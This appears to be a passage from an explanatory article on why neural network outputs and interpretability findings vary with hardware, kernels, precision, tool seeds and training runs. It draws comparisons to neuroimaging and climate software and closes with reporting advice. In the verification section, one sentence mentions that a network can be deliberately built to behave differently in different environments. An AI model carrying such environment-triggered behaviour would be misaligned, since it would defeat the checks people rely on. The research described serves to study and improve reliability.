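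While testing ReproFuse, Cooper and colleagues found that apparent hardware effects can have other causes. One model's standard prompt includes the current date. When a series of tests ran past midnight, the model's output appeared to depend on the GPU for up to 37.6% of problems, but the differences came from the changed date in the prompt.

None of these remedies changes the trained weights. The same Qwen3 weights gave 80 different answers with one set of kernels and a single answer with another. The variation therefore comes from engineering choices, mainly the choice of speed over a fixed order of operations, and not from neural networks as such. The kernels that cause it are conventional software, which people wrote as source code. Making answers repeatable does not make them more accurate. ReproFuse's rounding errors are about as large as LayerCast's, but they are the same on every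 machine.

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) that identical output shouldn't be the default goal. They say that a language model represents a range of possible answers, and that a tester who sees only one answer per prompt may miss rare but dangerous ones. They would rather have stable probabilities and meaning. This is a good argument against judging a model by one greedy answer. It is a weak argument against fixed-order kernels, because a tester can use those kernels to draw 1,000 random answers, each with a recorded seed, and then reproduce any dangerous answer exactly.

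### Brain scans and climate models

Conventional software that relies on floating-point arithmetic has the same problem. In *The Effects of FreeSurfer Version, Workstation Type, and Macintosh Operating System Version*, Gronenschild, Habets and colleagues (2012) tested FreeSurfer, a program that measures parts of the brain from scans. They processed the same 30 scans with three versions of the program, on Macintosh and Hewlett-Packard computers, and under two versions of the Mac operating system. Repeated runs on the same computer gave identical results.

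The measured volumes differed by 8.8% on average between the newest version of FreeSurfer and the two older ones, and by 64% for one small structure. This is unsurprising because the developers had changed the source code. Changing only the operating system also altered the volumes, by 3% to 4% on average, which is more surprising. These differences went in both directions and mostly cancelled out, and for volumes they were not statistically significant after correction for the number of structures tested. A study that compares large groups on the same system might not be affected, but one patient's measurement could change when the hospital updates its computers.

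Glatard, Lewis and colleagues (2015), in *Reproducibility of neuroimaging analyses across operating systems*, found out how this happens in a similar program, FSL. They ran it on two Linux systems whose standard mathematical libraries dated from 2006 and 2013, and recorded its calls to the library. On one scan, the two runs matched for about 43 million calls, until the two versions of the cosine function returned results that differed by the smallest possible amount. Within another million calls, the runs were calling different functions, probably because the program rounds some numbers to whole numbers and uses them to decide how many times to repeat a loop. If a number is very close to a rounding boundary, a change in its last digit adds or removes a repetition, much as it can swap two nearly tied tokens.

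The task in that run was to outline structures deep in the brain. Across 150 people, only 12.7% of the outlines were identical on the two systems. Most of the others overlapped almost completely, but a few overlapped poorly. A simpler task, separating the brain from the rest of the head, gave identical results for everyone.

Climate models are even more sensitive. *Keeping Science on Keel When Software Moves* (Ahn, Baker and colleagues, 2021) describes the Community Earth System Model, a program of nearly two million lines. When a compiler replaced separate multiplications and additions with a combined instruction that rounds once instead of twice, the simulated climate changed noticeably. In other physics software, compiler settings changed one result by as much as 190% and produced physically impossible negative densities.

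Climate scientists know that they can't expect identical output on a new computer. Baker (2015) says in *A new ensemble-based consistency test for the Community Earth System Model* that the model should give the same bits on the same machine with the same number of processors, but not on a different type of machine. The weather is chaotic, and Massonnet, Ménégoz and colleagues note in *Replicability of the EC-Earth3 Earth system model* that small errors in a simulation double every two or three days. The arithmetic in these models is accurate to about one part in 2^53, so a rounding error takes 53 doublings, or between three and a half and five months, to become as large as the weather itself.

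Scientists therefore check whether the new computer produces the same climate as a trusted one, even if the day-to-day weather differs. They run many simulations on each computer, with tiny differences at the start, and compare the statistics. E3SM's *Can We Switch Computers?* describes a further test, for another climate model, that checks whether rounding-level differences grow at the usual rate on the new machine.

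Massonnet and colleagues ran five 20-year climate simulations on each of two computer systems. An older version of their model produced a different climate on each, probably because of how it handled river water flowing into the sea around Antarctica. They found no such difference with a newer version. They recommend assuming that a climate model's results will change on a new system until someone has shown otherwise. They say the model can be made to produce bit-for-bit identical results, but this slows it down dramatically. Climate scientists, like companies that run chatbots, must therefore choose between speed and exact repeatability.

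Engineers can also trace these differences in conventional software. Ahn and colleagues describe a tool, FLiT, that compiles some of a program's files with trusted settings and the rest with new ones, then narrows the search until it finds the functions that change the result. In one example, engineers could make a program 9.4% faster with exactly the same results, or 39.6% faster if they accepted small differences.

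### Where an error can change a decision

The effect of rounding depends more on what a program does with its numbers than on whether it was trained. The written spam filter adds whole numbers of points, which a computer can do exactly and in any order, so rounding never changes its classification of an email. Much other conventional software also works only with whole numbers and text. The trained filter uses floating-point arithmetic, but it makes one decision per email, and rounding can change that decision only if z is extremely close to zero.

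An engineer can calculate how close. A standard result says that when a computer adds n numbers, in any order, the error is at most about

(n − 1) · u · (sum of the numbers' sizes)

where u is 2^(−24), or about 0.00000006, for FP32. Suppose every weight in the trained filter lies between −1 and 1, and an email contains 60 of the 500 words. Each hidden unit then adds at most 61 numbers, so its error is at most 60 × 0.00000006 × 61, or about 0.0002. Combining the eight units brings the largest possible error in z to about 0.002. Two servers that use FP32 can therefore disagree only about emails whose exact z is within 0.002 of zero.

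The same method is of little use for a large language model. Each layer can enlarge the errors from the previous layer, so after dozens of layers the worst case is far larger than the margins between tokens' scores. Errors measured on particular prompts are much smaller than this, but they don't guarantee small errors on other prompts. A language model also generates hundreds or thousands of tokens in a row, and each token affects all the later ones. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the reasoning model's BF16 outputs diverged after an average of only 65 tokens on the MATH500 problems.

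Errors in a climate model are no easier to bound, because chaos amplifies them until they are as large as the normal variation in the weather. But the model's users mostly want averages over many years, which can stay the same even when every individual day is different. Someone who asks a chatbot one question gets only one of its possible answers. A fixed order of additions is more useful to that person than a bound, because it removes the difference between machines without anyone having to calculate how large it could have been.

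## What these dependencies mean for claims about how a network works

Suppose a researcher studies the trained spam filter for a month and reports that hidden unit 3 detects messages about money. The report could be about any of these:

- one checkpoint, the file of 4,017 weights that the researcher studied
- one deployed model, the filter as it runs on the company's new server
- every filter that the same training program would produce from the same emails
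- spam-filtering networks in general

As worded, the claim is probably false of other training runs. The order of the hidden units is arbitrary, so the money detector might be unit 6 in another run. The researcher could claim instead that *some* hidden unit detects messages about money, but even that would be false of a run in which the detection was spread over several units.

The evidence the researcher needs depends on which of these the claim covers. For the checkpoint, it may be enough to set unit 3's output to zero and check that the verdicts on messages about money change while the others stay the same. For the deployed model, the researcher has to repeat the test on the server or show that the effect is much larger than any difference in rounding. For a claim about every run, the researcher has to train filters with several seeds and look for a money detector in each. For a claim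 about networks in general, the researcher also has to vary the architecture and the training emails.

Trott (2025) argues in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that the field has no clear principles for extending a finding from one network to others. The networks that researchers can study are also a poor sample of all possible networks, because companies and laboratories built them for their own purposes. Trott considers the objection that automated tools may soon examine each new network from scratch, making generalisation unnecessary. He replies that people would still need to describe which networks are alike. The objection seems right for a company that only wants to explain its own filter, but not for a scientist who wants to know what training tends to produce.

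### Proofs about exact arithmetic

Some researchers try to prove that a network will never make a particular mistake. A standard test case is a small network that helps aircraft avoid collisions. It receives five measurements, such as the distance and relative speed of another aircraft, and chooses one of five pieces of advice. One goal is to prove that it never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

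*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) points out that verifiers, the programs that produce such proofs, usually examine a description of the network in a file format called ONNX. This format doesn't record the order of operations, so it doesn't determine how results are rounded. The software that runs the network may also merge layers or choose between several algorithms. Most publications nevertheless assume that a proof about the description also holds for the running program. The paper calls the difference between the two the "implementation gap".

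In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish the theoretical model, f(x; θ), from the deployed model, r(x; θ, E). Here x is the input, θ is the weights, and E is the environment, which includes the precision, software and hardware. A verifier is theoretically sound if the limits it proves always hold for f, and practically sound if they hold for every value r can take. Szász and colleagues prove that a theoretically sound verifier can fail to be practically sound.

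They show that the problem already arises in simple addition. In exact arithmetic,

2^24 + 1 − 2^24 = 1

A computer that evaluates 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 in FP32 from left to right gets 0, because FP32 can't represent 2^24 + 1. If it subtracts first, it gets 1. A proof that the result is positive is therefore correct for the theoretical model but wrong for the deployment that gets 0. Making the verifier's arithmetic exact doesn't help, because the verifier would still be analyzing the theoretical model. Szász and colleagues also show that someone can deliberately make a network behave differently in different environments.

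For a small network, a proof can include a safety margin large enough to cover rounding errors. In the previous section, rounding in FP32 could change the trained filter's z by at most about 0.002 for an email containing 60 of the 500 words. Suppose a proof shows that z is at least 0.01 for every email that contains at most 60 of those words, including "password" but not "ticket". Every server that uses FP32 will then send those emails to the junk folder. A proof that z is at least 0.001 would not be enough. No useful limit on rounding error is available for a large language model.

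Conventional software has a similar gap, because a proof about source code doesn't rule out errors that the compiler introduces. The CompCert compiler largely closes that gap for C programs. For networks, Cordeiro and colleagues found only partial solutions. Tools that verify low-level code could in principle check the program that actually runs, but the size and complexity of neural network software make this difficult.

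### Comparing an effect with numerical noise

Most interpretability claims rest on measurements of a running network and, unlike proofs, aren't meant to hold for every possible input. For these claims, the measured effect needs to be larger than the differences between machines.

In an invented example, a language model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and has to predict the next word. It scores "Mary" 3.1 units higher than "John". When researchers remove a circuit, this lead falls to 0.8, a drop of 2.3. They also run the intact and damaged models on other GPUs and with other batch sizes, and numerical noise changes the lead by at most 0.02.

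The drop is the difference between two leads, and noise can change each lead by at most 0.02, so it can change the drop by at most 0.04. The drop will therefore be between 2.26 and 2.34 on any of these machines, and the claim that the circuit helps the model choose "Mary" holds on all of them. Removing the circuit divides the odds of "Mary" against "John" by e^2.3, or about 10, while noise of 0.02 changes the odds by only 2%.

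Suppose "Mary" leads by only 0.01 on another prompt. On a different machine the lead could be anywhere from −0.01 to 0.03, so the researchers can't claim that the model puts "Mary" ahead. They might still be able to claim a small *average* effect. If the noise varies randomly from prompt to prompt, averaging over 400 prompts makes it about 20 times smaller, and an average effect of 0.01 would stand out clearly.

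The noise in real models can be larger than 0.02. About 1% of the token probabilities that Fu and colleagues recorded varied by as much as 5 percentage points over 50 runs. For two equally likely words, that changes the lead by about 0.2, but a drop of 2.3 is still more than ten times as large. In a family of four models with 270 million to 12 billion weights, the noise in the probabilities didn't grow noticeably with model size.

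These results support the objection that most numerical noise is too small to matter to an explanation. Fu and colleagues also report that about 90% of the probabilities hardly changed. That figure somewhat overstates how stable they were, because the researchers recorded the ten most probable tokens at each step, and most of those had probabilities near zero that could hardly change. But the objection holds for the claims researchers usually make about a circuit, which concern the choice of a single word and rest on a large effect.

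A researcher might explain how a model solved a mathematics problem in 2,000 tokens of working, then find that another server produces different working. Even on a single GPU, Cooper and colleagues found that between 6% and 25% of answers generated with greedy decoding changed when the other requests in the batch changed. The explanation can still be true of the text the researcher studied, and the researcher can check it on another machine by feeding the recorded text back into the model instead of asking for a new answer.

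### Lower precision

The objection also doesn't cover quantization, in which engineers store the weights with fewer bits to save memory and time. Quantization changes the weights themselves, so its effects can be much larger than those of adding numbers in a different order.

A simple way to store weights in fewer bits is to scale them so that the largest becomes the largest available whole number, and then round the rest. Suppose the largest weight into hidden unit 3 is 1. With 8 bits, the largest whole number is 127, so the possible weights are 1/127 apart and the weight of −0.0417 from word 212 becomes −5/127, or −0.0394. With 4 bits, the largest whole number is 7, so the possible weights are 1/7 apart and the same weight becomes 0. An explanation that relied on the connection between word 212 and unit 3 would be false for the 4-bit filter.

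Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, tested how well findings survive this rounding. Duan used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Duan applied the same autoencoder, without retraining it, to the original and the rounded model on the same text. A feature survived if its activity in the two models had a correlation above 0.9. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

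| Bits per weight | Features that survived | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 27.7% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 12.4% | +46.1% |

Comparing the original model with itself gave a survival rate of 100%, as it should. At 7 bits, the model predicted text slightly better than the original even though almost a fifth of its features had failed the test. At 6 bits, perplexity rose or fell depending on how Duan divided the text. An engineer who checked only perplexity could therefore miss a large change inside the model.

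At 6 bits, the features that "failed" were degraded rather than lost, since none had a correlation below 0.5. The share that survives also depends on the threshold. In a smaller model at 6 bits, 80% of features survived with a threshold of 0.8, but only 44% with 0.95. The autoencoder was also made for the original model, so it might miss a feature that the rounded model still uses in a slightly different form. Duan used the simplest kind of rounding, whereas engineers often use more careful methods.

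Other evidence is mixed. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) reports no major effect that should discourage people from quantization, though the effects varied by model and task. Rabbi (2026), in *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, tested five image classifiers at 8 and 4 bits and found that stable accuracy was not a reliable sign of stable explanations. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) describes the use of mechanistic tools on quantized models as still "preliminary". An explanation found at 16 bits will probably hold at 8, but researchers should retest it before applying it to a 4-bit model.

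### One network, different lists of features

Even when the weights, software and hardware stay the same, the explanation can depend on the tool. At a given point in a language model, the activity for each token is a list of numbers, h. A sparse autoencoder approximates it as

h ≈ z_1·e_1 + z_2·e_2 + … + z_F·e_F + a constant

Each e_i is a fixed list of numbers that represents one feature, and z_i is how active that feature is. For any one token, most of the z_i are zero. Researchers guess what a feature means by reading the passages where its z_i is high. The autoencoder is a small neural network, so its training also starts from random weights.

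Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only this starting point. They counted a feature as shared if the other autoencoder had a counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Two autoencoders with about 33,000 features each, trained on a language model with 160 million weights, shared 42% of their features. With 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders shared 30%. Earlier studies had found more than 90%, but with a different type of autoencoder and fewer features.

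Some of the unshared features had convincing explanations. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in the other autoencoder was about something else. A researcher who had trained only the other autoencoder would not have found it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the model's activity, not a complete list of what the model uses.

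Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature found by one autoencoder reappeared in about 75% of the others. About half of the features reappeared almost every time, and about a tenth almost never did. The 75% figure isn't directly comparable with the figures of 30% and 42%, because the model, the number of features and the matching rule differed.

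The features that reappeared also mattered more to the model's predictions. When Gerasimov and colleagues switched off some of these stable features, the predictions worsened much more than when they switched off four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features were active less often, and many responded to superficial patterns such as fragments of words.

As a group, the unstable features covered much the same part of the model's activity in every autoencoder, but each autoencoder divided that part up differently, just as two maps of the same town can have grids at different angles. A claim about the whole group may therefore be reproducible even if a claim about one feature isn't.

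Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on an untrained copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Hardly any features reappeared reliably, yet many explanations of the features still scored highly under an automatic method. So a plausible explanation is weak evidence that a network has learned a feature, and reappearance is a better test. Researchers can also choose a more stable type of autoencoder. With one older type, 81% of the features were stable and almost none were unstable, but it reproduced the model's activity less accurately.

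### One network, different circuits

Circuits have a similar problem. To find one, researchers usually estimate how much each connection in a network contributes to a task, average the estimates over a set of examples, and keep the most important connections. A different set of examples can give a different circuit.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured this with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If two circuits have 10 connections each and share 7, 13 connections appear in at least one, so the index is 7/13, or about 0.54.

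They tested three language models on three tasks, including the one with John and Mary. For each, they drew 100 new sets of examples at random from the original set, so that some examples appeared more than once and others not at all. The resulting circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, close to that of the example above, and on average gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of examples. With newly generated or reworded examples, the index was about 0.8. Changing the method's settings sometimes had a much larger effect, with an index as low as 0.07.

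This adds to the earlier but different finding that many circuits can explain one small network. A network may have several circuits that work equally well, or it may have a single circuit that the method fails to find reliably. Méloux and colleagues say they can't tell from their results which is the case.

Some of the instability evidently comes from the methods. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a method for finding circuits in image classifiers. Across 40 repeated runs, the circuits it found overlapped by more than 95%, even for the least stable classes. That was an easier test, because only the random choices within the method changed. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports overlaps of 0.8 to 1.0 across three runs, even though both the examples and the seed changed.

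Two circuits can also have different connections and still do much the same thing. *CircuitSteer* (2026) used circuits to compute a direction in the model's activity that could be adjusted to change its behaviour. Circuits from different examples overlapped only partly (Jaccard index 0.58 to 0.77), but the directions computed from them were very similar (cosine similarity 0.90 to 0.97). A claim about the direction would therefore have been safer than a claim about any one connection.

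### Other checkpoints, training runs and sizes

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed circuits in language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, over 300 billion tokens of training text. Each Pythia model has 154 published checkpoints.

Attention heads are the separate parts of a model's attention mechanism. In the task with John and Mary, "name-mover" heads copy the right name to the end of the sentence. In the Pythia model with 160 million weights, one head in layer 4 began doing this after about 4 billion training tokens and abruptly stopped after about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model continued to solve the task. A claim that this head copies names would have been true of some checkpoints and false of later ones.

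The algorithm was more stable than the heads. Tigges and colleagues worked out the algorithm's steps at the end of training, then measured how much the model relied on each step at earlier checkpoints. Once the circuit had formed, these reliance scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that contribute most directly to the answer. Larger models used a similar algorithm, though the 160-million-weight model lacked one type of head that the others had.

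This gives some hope that an explanation of one checkpoint will apply to the next. But with a score of 50%, the model may also be doing something else. Tigges and colleagues studied only four simple tasks and examined the algorithm closely over training for just one of them. They think that harder tasks, which a model could solve in more ways, may well show less agreement. Grokking is a clear case of two checkpoints from the same run using different algorithms.

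Separate runs are a harder test than checkpoints of one run, which share a history. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 50 copies of each of their smaller language models from different random starting weights. They matched each attention head with the head in the same layer of another copy that attended to the most similar words. In one model with eight layers, the average similarity was about 1.0 in layer 1 but only 0.70 in layer 5. These averages somewhat overstate how alike the copies are, because they use the best match among several heads.

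In the deeper layers, the unstable heads tended to matter more to the model's output than the stable ones, so researchers can't assume that whatever varies between runs is unimportant. The unstable autoencoder features, however, mattered less than the stable ones. Bali and colleagues also found that a training method that shrinks large weights made the heads considerably more stable, so how far a finding carries over to other runs depends partly on how the network is trained.

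Trott suggests that researchers should say how two networks are alike. Parts of two networks might do the same job, sit in the same place, appear at the same stage of training, or have the same connections to other parts. He compared heads that attend to the previous token across nine training runs for each of four sizes of Pythia model. In nearly all the runs, these heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. Their position varied much more. In the smallest model, they were sometimes in layer 3 and sometimes in layer 4.

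So claims about when these heads appear hold for many runs, but their locations may be specific to a single run. Trott measured which words the heads attend to, not how the model uses that information, so he hasn't shown that they all serve the same function. They are also among the simplest heads a language model could have.

The induction head is a better candidate for a claim about language models in general. If a text has contained "Mrs Dalloway" and the word "Mrs" comes up again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Dalloway" next. Researchers have found these heads in models of many sizes, where they usually appear early in training. Predicting repeated text is useful to any language model, which may be why so many learn to do it this way.

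### What to report

Someone who wants others to be able to check a claim about how a network works should state:

- the exact checkpoint, and whether anyone trained it further afterwards
- the precision of the weights and of the arithmetic
- the software, including the versions of the numerical libraries and the settings and random seed of the interpretability tool
- the hardware and the batch size
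- the inputs tested, and how much the result changed with a different sample of them
- the size of the effect next to the size of the numerical noise, such as a drop of 2.3 against noise of 0.02

For circuits, Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the search on at least 100 random samples of the examples and reporting the average overlap. They tentatively suggest a minimum Jaccard index of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable. By that standard, their own average of 0.56 would need a warning. When the overlap is below 0.8, researchers should be cautious about claims that depend on individual connections, but the circuit can still be useful, as the similar directions in *CircuitSteer* show.

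The list is enough for a claim about one checkpoint or one deployed model. For a claim about every run, researchers also have to report how many runs they examined and how many showed the same thing. The engineer can train 50 more spam filters in an afternoon to check such a claim. Hardly anyone can afford a second run of the largest language models, so for now most findings about them are about one set of weights.
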